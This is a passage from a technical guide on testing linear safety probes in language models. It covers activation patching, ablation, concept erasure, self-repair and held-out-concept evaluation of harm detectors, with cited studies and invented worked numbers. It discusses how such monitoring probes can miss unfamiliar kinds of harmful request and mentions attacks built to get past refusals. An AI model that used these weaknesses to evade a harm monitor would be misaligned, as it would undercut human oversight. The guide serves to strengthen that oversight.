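That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result even worse, but a patch along the unit vector $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives the full 5. The misleading direction $v$ passes the test as well. This is because a single output can read only one direction, so the readable parts of $v$ and neuron 3 differ only in length. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction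 is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes $v$ look like the real pathway. They argue that real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix components that have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result matters, since the 46.7% effect changed only 4.2% of the answers. They note that a large percentage can reflect a small change, as when a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds. In GPT-2, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so the patch lowered the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial change, even if the top answer usually stayed the same.

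Both groups accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about what this shows about the model. For a safety probe, a dormant pathway can be useful for steering. But because the pathway is inactive in normal runs, it doesn't support the claim that the model uses the probe's direction to judge harm, whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

### Comparing the direction with the whole activation

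Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every direction patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that point.

They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network, the sum is exact. Changing the input from 1 to 5 changes the output by 4. Neuron 3 contributes 4, the misleading direction $v$ contributes 4, and the remaining direction, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, contributes −4. The last two contributions always cancel in a normal run, but patching along $v$ alone removes the cancellation. Similarly, in GPT-2, patching one direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole has an effect of −8%, so the rest must contribute roughly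 −55%.

Patching a direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. Trained directions very often have the larger effect, even in the residual stream. In six small models, DAS directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. For the film reviews, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%.

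Most of the excess seems to come from the training objective. These directions were trained to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible, which rewards ever larger effects. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The median effect of these directions there was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, the median effect was within 3% of it.

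A probe isn't trained to produce a large patching effect, so its direction is less likely to act through a dormant pathway, though it can still do so by accident. If patching along the direction has a clear effect but patching the whole activation has none, the team shouldn't conclude that the model normally uses the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch that location together with other parts of the prompt before ruling out a role for it, in case its information matters only in combination.

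Even a close match between the two patches can be misleading. If the team computes $w$ from a single pair, the difference of means is the difference between the two activations, so patching along it reproduces the whole-activation patch exactly. The two patches also nearly match if every pair swaps "cheat" for "thank", even if the direction represents only those two verbs. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The test pairs therefore need to be new and worded differently from the training pairs.

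Suppose that on such pairs, patching the whole activation at layer 20 gives a score of 0.60, patching only the probe's direction gives 0.50, and patching everything except that direction gives 0.10. Then most of the information about harm that the model passes on from that activation lies along the probe's direction. If the three scores were 0.05, 0.50 and −0.45, patching the direction would have the same effect, but the model would normally pass on almost no information about harm from that activation.

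## What an ablation result does and does not establish

Removing a probe's direction doesn't by itself show whether the model needs the concept, because the concept often remains as readable as before. This applies both when the model's behaviour changes a lot, which people usually take to mean that it needs the concept, and when nothing changes, which they usually take to mean that it doesn't.

### Two copies of the same information

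Jiang explains the problem with a layer that has only two numbers per token. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and suppose the layer stores it twice:

$$h = (y,\; y)$$

If the probe reads only the first number, its direction is $(1, 0)$, and removing that direction turns every activation into $(0, y)$. The old probe now scores every request 0, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second number.

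If the later layers use the first number, the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but if they use the second, its behaviour doesn't change. In both cases the layer still encodes exactly which requests were harmful, so the ablation can't show whether the model needs this information.

A probe with an L2 penalty would split its weight equally between two perfect copies, and removing its direction would delete both. If the copies differ, for instance because one is noisier, removing the direction can leave some of the information behind. In the earlier two-number example, the first number was noisier, and the corrected probe direction, $(0.25, 4)$, had an AUROC of 0.93. Removing that direction leaves the two group averages 0.94 apart, almost entirely in the first number, and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63. A layer with thousands of numbers can have many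 such leftovers, and together they may allow a new probe to match the old one.

The refit check tests whether an ablation removed the concept from the activations. The team applies the ablation to its saved activations, trains a new probe on them with the same settings, and scores the new probe on held-out prompts. This takes one extra fit and no extra runs of the model. If the new probe works about as well as the original, the ablation removed one way of reading the concept but not the concept itself.

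The same problem weakens the argument that if removing a direction stops a behaviour, the direction must be the model's representation of a concept. Removing the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues makes a model refuse much less, so the direction is useful for controlling refusals. But the drop in refusals doesn't show that the model has lost its information about harm. In the two-copy example, deleting the first number can stop a behaviour completely even though a perfect copy of the information remains, unused.

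### Removing every readable copy

To test whether the model needs the concept, the team has to remove enough directions that no linear probe can read it. This is subspace erasure. Elazar and colleagues did it for amnesic probing with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe on the saved activations.
2. Score it on validation data, and stop if it does no better than guessing.
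3. Otherwise, remove its direction from every activation and return to step 1.

A forward hook then removes all the collected directions while the model runs. If $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the hook returns

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot w_i)\, w_i$$

Removing many directions damages a model regardless of what those directions encode, so the control is to remove the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues ran both the ablation and this control on BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence and represents each token with 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

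| Information erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases start | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The result for parts of speech is the most convincing, because erasing them did 28 points more damage than erasing random directions. Erasing grammatical relations did even more total damage, but it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and erasing random directions did almost as much.

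Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased too much. They gave the model the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

*LEACE* (2023) describes a more economical method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat giving every input the same answer (as measured by logistic loss, among others) exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. For two labels, the smallest change that does this simplifies to

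$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations. The method measures the score with the covariance-corrected probe but subtracts along the difference of means. In the two-number example, with $\Delta\mu = (1,1)$ and $\mu = (0,0)$, the average unsafe activation is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its score is 2.125 and $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ is 4.25, so the method subtracts half of $(1,1)$ and leaves $(0,0)$. The average safe activation ends up in the same place.

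Ordinary ablation of the difference of means also makes the averages equal, so the team has a reason to try it alongside the logistic-regression direction, although it changes the activations more. In the two-number example, removing $(1,1)$ leaves no information that a new probe could use.

Llorente-Saguer's new probes could still detect harmful requests after such a removal. In real data, the two groups' averages on new prompts never match exactly, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can stay above chance even when the averages match. Suppose three safe prompts all score 0, while three unsafe ones score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, but the unsafe prompt scores higher in six of the nine safe-unsafe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The team should therefore report how well a new probe can still detect unsafe prompts after the erasure, whichever erasure method it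 used.

### Small models that track a running state

Jiang compared ablation with subspace erasure on three artificial tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they change places. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained five kinds of model on each task, including transformers and Mamba models, with four random starts each, for a total of 60 models. Each model has four layers and 128 numbers per token.

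In the refit check, removing one direction and fitting a new probe changed probe accuracy by no more than 0.02 in 58 of the 60 models. On brackets, a probe on the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 both before the removal and after the refit. On parity, a probe on Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. On brackets, the ablation still reduced the model's task accuracy by about a third, so task accuracy can drop sharply while the information stays fully readable.

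Jiang then repeated the removal up to 100 times and measured the relative drop:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

If a parity model's accuracy falls from 99% to 60%, where chance is 50%, the drop is $39/49$, or about 0.80. On parity and permutations, removing a single direction produced drops between 0 and 0.049. Erasing a subspace produced average drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and model type, while erasing random subspaces of the same size produced drops of at most 0.039.

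The same reversal appeared in two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Removing one direction from the last layer reduced Pythia's performance by 0.036 and Mamba's by almost nothing. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced performance by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. A team that tested only one direction could have concluded that neither model used the readable information.

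The refit result is very consistent, but the evidence that the models depend on the information is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because the erasures were often incomplete. Only 4 of 16 fine-tuned models reached chance before Jiang's limit on the number of directions, and new parity probes on Mamba-130M were still right 63.5% of the time. In a four-layer LSTM, new probes still read parity with 85.9% accuracy after 100 removals, yet the model had lost 0.965 of its above-chance accuracy. This result is ambiguous in the same way as a large drop after removing one direction, since the model clearly depended on something that Jiang removed, but probes could still read parity.

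The choice of layer is another problem. Nearly all the parity and permutation tests were at or near the last layer, after which a model typically has little left besides a normalisation step and a linear readout. If no linear probe can read parity there, the model's readout will probably fail too, so a large drop after a complete erasure is almost guaranteed. The bracket tests on four-layer models used earlier layers, so they are more informative about later computation. Removing 32 directions from the transformer's first layer caused a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. But none of the bracket erasures was complete, even with 100 directions removed.

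Results also varied widely between random starts. The drop for the fine-tuned Pythia models had a standard deviation of 0.35. One small Mamba model lost nothing on parity even after Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer and the accuracy of new probes had fallen to 51.4%. This is hard to explain unless the probes missed something that the model's readout could still use. For single directions, an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two kinds of parity model, well above the 4.9% maximum in the main text. Subspace erasure still did much more damage to the transformer, but the contrast may be less stark than the main text implies.

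A small drop in accuracy can also come from testing the wrong layer. In the Mamba-130M models fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate (99.0%) at the last layer, but ablating its direction there removed 0.7% of above-chance accuracy. Four layers earlier, ablating the direction from that layer's probe removed 46%. The ablation is therefore worth running at several layers, including some where the probe is less accurate.

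### Self-repair

Even a complete erasure at one layer can have little effect because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to compensate for missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found similar compensation for individual attention heads across ordinary training text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

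*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" after an ablation is simpler than its name suggests, because a later component just stops opposing the removed signal, rather than detecting the damage and compensating for it. Suppose one component adds 5 to the logit difference, and a later one always subtracts 0.4 for each unit the first adds. In a normal run, the total is $5 - 2 = 3$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, and the later component appears to have repaired 2 units of damage.

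Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. They weakened the signal in the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict, and measured how much each later component contributed:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they hold the value for the opposite answer. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the effects at two strengths in between fairly well. The researchers chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for "true" and "false", so the share of opposing components may be quite different elsewhere.

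On this account, a small drop can accurately measure a component's net effect on the answer and still understate its direct contribution. To test separately whether later layers recover the information itself, a team can train new probes on those layers' activations from the ablated run. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. After erasures in the second half of the model, the loss was 17 to 46 points. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn.

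### Parts of a direction can have different effects

A probe's direction usually combines several features, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers and studied a probe at layer 20 that distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

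The team ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, but chance would predict fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" each time, so the changes didn't come from a general breakdown.

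The gap was narrower when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features changed 8.5%. The 27% is therefore a favourable figure, although shared features also changed more answers than probe-only features in all five repetitions with different samples.

Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction did affect behaviour, since removing all of it changed 18.1% of answers. The probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed about 6% of answers, whereas removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score changed 17.6%. That contribution also depends on how strongly each feature fires.

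Removing 16 shared features changed 12.1% of answers, but the researchers' conclusion that these features account for two thirds of the direction's effect is doubtful. Removing a feature deletes its whole vector, not just the part along the probe's direction. Removing all 16 changed the probe's score by only about 5%, so much of their effect may have come through other directions.

The changes didn't make the model more honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A team that counted only changed answers might have concluded that it could switch off deception. The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, so the exact proportions may differ in other setups.

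### Reading without steering

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe a direction that is readable on new prompts but has no clear effect on choices. They studied the realization effect, a finding from economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They computed the direction as a difference of means at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs and in 26 of 28 pairs from a separate source.

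They then added the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 francs when they steered towards "settled" at strength 50, and by 12 francs when they steered the opposite way at the same strength. If the direction controlled the wager, steering one way should have raised it and steering the other way should have lowered it.

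This result does not establish that the model ignores the information, because Walsh and Barkett steered only the final token at one layer and didn't ablate the direction. The model's choices hadn't followed the human pattern even without steering, so there may have been little behaviour for the direction to control. When they asked the model to classify the outcomes, steering along a similar direction raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. The direction may therefore affect how the model classifies outcomes without affecting its wagers.

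Ablating and steering the same direction can also give conflicting results. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions about cause and effect and compared each with a version that swapped the two. Removing the main direction that separated the two versions at layer 27 shrank the difference between the model's next-token probabilities by 96%. But changing only the score on that direction moved accuracy on the harder questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, so the layer contained enough information to change them.

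The 96% drop is less impressive than it looks, because the removed direction was defined as the main difference between the paired prompts, and the layer is close to the output. Least-squares concept erasure, which removes the same distinction in a different way, reduced the same measure by only 22%. A team should therefore report how it removed the concept along with the size of the drop.

### Claims that each pattern of results allows

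The table applies only if the probe was tested on new prompts and the ablated model still performs normally on unrelated questions. "Fails" means "performs no better than chance". Every claim applies only to the layer and behaviour the team tested.

| Original probe | Behaviour after removing its direction | New probe after that removal | Result of subspace erasure | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
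| Fails | Any result | Not needed | Not needed | Linear probes did not find the concept |
| Works | No change | Works, or not tested | Not tested | The concept is readable, but the behaviour does not depend on this direction alone |
| Works | Changes more than with random directions | Works, or not tested | Not tested | The behaviour depends on this direction, but the model may not need the concept |
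| Works | Changes more than with random directions | Fails | Already complete | The behaviour depends on what linear probes can read |
| Works | Either | Works | Behaviour changes more than with a random subspace, and new probes fail | The behaviour depends on what linear probes can read |
| Works | Either | Works | Behaviour changes more than with a random subspace, but new probes still work | The behaviour depends on the removed directions, but the model may not need the concept |
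| Works | Either | Works | Behaviour changes no more than with an equally damaging random subspace | The erasure gives no evidence that the model uses the concept |
| Works | Either | Works | No change, and new probes fail | The behaviour does not need the concept in linearly readable form at this layer, though later layers may recover it |

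## How to run a held-out-concept test

The tests so far don't show how a probe trained on fraud will classify a request for something absent from its training data, such as instructions for building a weapon. A held-out-concept test measures this. The team trains the probe on every concept except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until each concept has been left out once. If the safe prompts are poorly chosen, a probe that has learned nothing about harm can still score high.

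### Four levels of holding out

Test prompts can differ from training prompts in several ways. The table goes from the weakest test to the strongest.

| New in the test set | Still shared with the training set | What a high score counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Datasets, concepts and the source of the safe prompts | The probe memorised individual prompts |
| Datasets | Many of the concepts | The probe relies on the habits of one dataset |
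| Concepts | The source of the safe prompts | The probe detects only the training concepts |
| Concepts and safe prompts | Little beyond language and general format | The probe only recognises the training set's safe prompts |

Probes usually do well on new prompts from datasets they were trained on. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on such prompts, compared with 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. But a held-out dataset doesn't always contain new concepts. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe flagged 71% of their prompts when only one of the two was held out, and 45% when both were.

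How the safe prompts are held out also affects the result. When Fomin left out all five purely benign datasets together instead of one at a time, the probe wrongly flagged 9.5% of their prompts, up from 5.8%.

The order in the table isn't strict. If the same people wrote the prompts for every concept in the same style, a new concept from that dataset may be easier than a familiar concept from another one. Removing more training data can even raise accuracy. In Fomin's study, accuracy on one set of attacks hidden in emails rose by 9.9 points when the two similar datasets were also removed. Ideally, the held-out concept should also come from a new source.

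### Fixing the concepts first

The team should write down its list of concepts before it sees any held-out scores. Otherwise the team may be tempted to drop a concept with a bad score as "a different kind of harm", or to merge it with an easier one. Sim and Park (2026) took a similar precaution in *Geometry-Lite*. Before comparing probes on seven safety benchmarks, they named the three they considered hardest.

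The held-out concept also needs to be different enough from the training concepts. CatQA, a public collection of harmful requests, has 11 categories with five subcategories each, but some of the categories overlap. "Scamming" is under fraud and deception, while "financial fraud" and "investment scams" are under economic harm. "Weapons" is under illegal activity, and "weapon making" is under physical harm. If fraud and deception is held out, the probe still trains on plenty of fraud from the other ten categories. Holding out a single subcategory is an even weaker test, since ransomware, for example, is probably similar to the trojans and spyware the probe was trained on.

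Some prompts belong to two concepts however carefully the team draws the boundaries. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give the example of a request to write malware that steals personal data. They exclude such prompts from the malware data when testing on privacy violations. Overlapping prompts are just as much of a problem in the test set, where a probe could flag them by detecting only the malware. The simplest solution is to label each prompt with every concept it fits and drop those with more than one label.

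The search for duplicates has to cover all the datasets together. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of the copies were benign. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so a held-out benign prompt may also be in the training set.

### Training without the left-out concept

The whole test fits in a short loop:

```
for C in concepts:
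    rest      = prompts from every concept except C
    settings  = choose_layer_and_penalty(rest)
    probe     = fit(rest, settings)
    threshold = choose_threshold(probe, rest)
    report(C, auroc, recall, false_positive_rate)
```

Mistakes are most likely in the second line inside the loop, which chooses the layer. The layer that does best on new prompts from familiar concepts may not be the best for unfamiliar ones, so the team should choose it with a second rotation inside the first. Tsatsos did this with the eight groups of XSTest prompts. After setting one group aside, Tsatsos fitted a difference of means to six of the other seven at every layer, scored it on the remaining group, and repeated this until each of the seven had been scored. The final probe used the layer with the best average score.

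For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group was held out. The team needs to know about this variation, but it doesn't justify going back to pick one layer by hand, because a held-out-concept test evaluates the whole procedure for building a probe, including the choice of layer.

With six concepts, 32 layers and four penalty strengths, the inner rotation takes $6 \times 5 \times 32 \times 4 = 3{,}840$ fits, or only about an hour at one second each. Sim and Park also chose the layer for their best single-layer probe using only the six training benchmarks. But in a comparison of several models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its average accuracy on the left-out datasets, which lets the test data influence the probe. With so few layers to choose from, the effect on the average was probably small.

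The threshold must also come from the training concepts. The team can set aside some safe prompts from those concepts, choose the threshold that flags 1% of them, and apply it unchanged to the left-out concept. Many papers instead report recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, which measures how well the probe could do with a threshold fitted to the new concept. Nobody would have that threshold in practice. The two results can differ a lot, since Fomin's best threshold was a probability of 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. The team should also report the false-positive rate on the new concept's safe prompts, because it may no longer be close to 1%.

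Each concept needs its own AUROC because every pass through the loop trains a different probe, and scores from different probes aren't on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives its harmful prompt a 3 and its safe prompt a 1, while another gives its harmful prompt a 0 and its safe prompt a −2. Both separate their prompts perfectly, but combining the scores gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the first probe's safe prompt scores higher than the second probe's harmful prompt. Fomin combined the scores because most of the datasets contain only one class, so an AUROC can't be computed for each of them separately.

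In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) made up for the missing safe prompts by comparing each dataset's attacks with the same pool of benign prompts. They warn that differences between the probes still affect the absolute scores, so they draw their conclusions from changes in the scores.

After the rotation, the team can train a final probe on all the concepts. No concept is then left to test it on, so the team has to estimate its performance on new concepts from the scores of the probes in the rotation. If the team changes the prompts or the pooling rule after seeing those scores, the left-out concepts become validation data. It is therefore sensible to keep one or two concepts out of the project entirely until the design is final.

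### The shared-safe-prompts error

The main cause of a false pass on a held-out-concept test is using the same safe dataset as the contrast for every concept. The probe can then learn to detect whether an example comes from that dataset, and this works for any new concept contrasted with it.

Suppose 90% of the harmful prompts in every concept are questions, while the safe prompts are mostly commands and only 10% questions. A probe that detects only questions scores the harmful prompt higher in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of harmful-safe pairs. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. It stays at 0.90 when fraud, weapons or hate speech is held out, because 90% of the harmful prompts in those concepts are questions too. If the held-out concept is instead tested against its own safe prompts, and 90% of those are also questions, the AUROC falls to 0.50.

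Datasets differ in many ways besides the share of questions, and models represent these differences clearly. A linear classifier trained on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B could tell which of Fomin's 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time. *False Sense of Security* (2025) traces the success of several probes for malicious prompts to instructional phrasing and trigger words. Phrasing is the more dangerous cue in a held-out-concept test because it can easily be the same throughout a dataset, while trigger words often differ between concepts.

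The same error can make different concepts seem to share a direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (*Death by a Thousand Directions*, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories. Each probe had its own ten harmful prompts, but ten Alpaca prompts served as the safe examples for all of them. At all but one layer of a Llama model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. They concluded that the harmful concepts lie close to one line.

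There is another possible explanation. For differences of means, each concept's direction has two parts:

$$\Delta\mu_k = (m - a) + c_k$$

Here $a$ is the average Alpaca activation, $m$ is what all the CatQA prompts have in common, and $c_k$ is specific to concept $k$. If all these parts are orthogonal and $m - a$ is twice as long as each $c_k$, the directions for any two concepts have a cosine similarity of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. The similarity would be this high even if $m - a$ represented only the difference in style between CatQA and Alpaca.

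Five of the 55 subcategories cover financial advice, such as tax planning and retirement planning. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, these five contribute 9% of the total, so a single direction can't reach 95% without including part of them. If CatQA's questions about retirement are less harmful than its questions about terrorism, the shared direction probably represents something in addition to harm.

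*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a probe trained on 300 AdvBench and 300 Alpaca prompts, and notes that the probe may have used differences in source, topic or phrasing because each label came from a single dataset. A quick check is to score harmless prompts from a third source alongside the Alpaca ones. Both sets are safe, so a good harm probe should barely separate them (AUROC near 0.5). If the new prompts score much higher for harm than the Alpaca ones, that suggests the probe has learned to recognise Alpaca.

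Each concept should have its own safe prompts, which are left out of the probe's training data together with its harmful ones. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, built suitable data from CatQA's categories, with 100 matched pairs for each category. One harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless partner asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. But they kept only pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so a probe trained on these pairs might detect refusal instead of harm.

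Each of Tsatsos's eight groups also contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Giving each group its own safe prompts doesn't remove every shared cue, such as phrasing patterns typical of a language model that drafted all the pairs. Running the text-only baseline in the same rotation helps detect these cues, as does including at least one concept from a different author.

### An invented example with six concepts

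In this example with invented numbers, a team trains probes on six concepts, each with its own safe prompts. The probes reach an AUROC of 0.98 on new prompts from those concepts. The team then leaves each concept out of training in turn and sets the threshold to flag 1% of the training concepts' safe prompts.

| Left-out concept | AUROC | Recall | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.93 | 58% | 1% |
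| Malware | 0.90 | 51% | 2% |
| Drugs | 0.88 | 66% | 9% |
| Fraud | 0.84 | 33% | 2% |
| Privacy violation | 0.71 | 9% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 0.52 | 2% | 2% |

The mean AUROC of 0.80 doesn't describe any of the six concepts well. Four are clearly better, and hate speech is close to chance. If the probe is used as an alarm, the worst result may matter most, because people who want to misuse the model can choose what to ask for. Recall is higher for drug requests than for weapons requests even though AUROC is lower for drugs, but only because the threshold is too low for prompts about drugs, so the probe also flags 9% of the harmless ones.

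To see how uncertain the mean is, suppose each concept has 500 harmful and 500 safe test prompts, or 6,000 in all. Resampling the prompts would give a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.81. That interval describes the average over these six concepts and leaves out the uncertainty about any others. The AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.156 across concepts, so the interval for the average over concepts of this kind is

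$$0.80 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{0.156}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.63 \text{ to } 0.96$$

where 2.57 is the value from Student's t distribution for a sample of six. Ten times as many prompts would barely change this interval, because most of the variation is between concepts. With 20 concepts and the same spread, the margin would shrink from 0.16 to 0.07. The sample size for a claim about new concepts is therefore six.

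This interval is for an average. The equivalent interval for a single new concept is wider, at $0.80 \pm 0.43$, so its AUROC could be anywhere from below chance to perfect.

Both calculations are also slightly optimistic because they assume the six results are independent, but any two of the probes share four of their five training concepts. Tsatsos points out the same problem with the eight XSTest groups and relies more on whether the result holds in all four model families and on a separate set of prompts. The team also didn't draw its six concepts at random from all possible harms, and no formula can correct for that.

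The small sample also limits comparisons between two probes. If one probe beats the other on all six concepts, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2/2^6 = 0.03$. If it wins on all five of five concepts, $p = 0.06$, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. David and Fomin note that with their nine datasets, the smallest possible p-value of a similar test is 0.004. To gain statistical power, they count the 27 combinations of nine datasets and three models, and their method does better in 22. But the three results for each dataset are probably similar, so this count overstates the evidence.

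Their study also shows that an average can hide large changes on individual datasets. They appended instructions to the user's message before reading the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model to read the message carefully lowered the mean AUROC by only 0.4 points. But the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 on HarmBench and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a collection of attempts to extract a password.

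### Removing a direction learned without the concept

A direction can detect a new concept even if the model doesn't use it for that concept. The causal version of the test uses the same rotation. For a left-out concept such as fraud, the team runs the model on new fraud requests and removes one of three directions:

- the direction learned from every concept except fraud
- a direction learned from other fraud requests
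- a random direction with similar variance

The team can again measure behaviour as the share of requests that the model judges harmful by answering "Certainly". If the team uses mean ablation, it should exclude all fraud prompts when computing the average score for the first direction.

In another invented example, the model normally answers "Certainly" to 90% of fraud requests. Removing the direction learned without fraud lowers this to 70%, compared with 60% for the fraud direction and 89% for the random direction. After subtracting the random direction's effect, the direction learned without fraud has $19/29$, or about two thirds, of the fraud direction's effect. If even the fraud direction had no effect, this fraction would be meaningless, because the model's judgement might not depend on any single direction at that layer.

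Orgad and colleagues did a similar experiment with models' weights. They found the weights that contributed most to harmful answers in one category, set to zero the ones that weren't important for ordinary tasks, and tested each model on another category with attacks designed to get past its refusals. Harmful answers decreased substantially for almost every pair of categories. In a separate control, zeroing random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect. The models could still recognise harmful requests afterwards, so the experiment is evidence of a shared mechanism for producing harmful answers, but not of one for judging harm.

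The part of a direction specific to one concept can also affect judgements of harm. Park and colleagues computed a general harm direction from all 11 categories and subtracted each category direction's projection onto it. They then added what remained to harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm. For hate speech and adult content, the model answered "Certainly" much more often. Several other categories had almost no effect at the same strength, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. A direction learned without hate speech might therefore miss part of what the model uses to judge it.

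Park and colleagues found that the category-specific parts usually moved later activations towards the general direction, and by more than random directions did, even though these parts were at right angles to it where they were added. The fraud-specific part could therefore restore the general direction after a single-layer ablation, which makes a failed ablation harder to interpret. This is another reason to repeat the ablation at all layers.

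Reading and ablation together give four possible outcomes for each left-out concept.

| AUROC on the new concept | Effect of removing the direction | Conclusion for this concept |
|---|---|---|
| High | Larger than for a random direction | The direction detects the concept, and the model's judgement depends on it |
| High | No larger | The direction may work as an alarm, but there is no evidence that the model uses it |
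| Near 0.5 | Larger than for a random direction | The model's judgement depends on the direction, but the direction can't detect the concept |
| Near 0.5 | No larger | There is no evidence that the direction applies to the concept |

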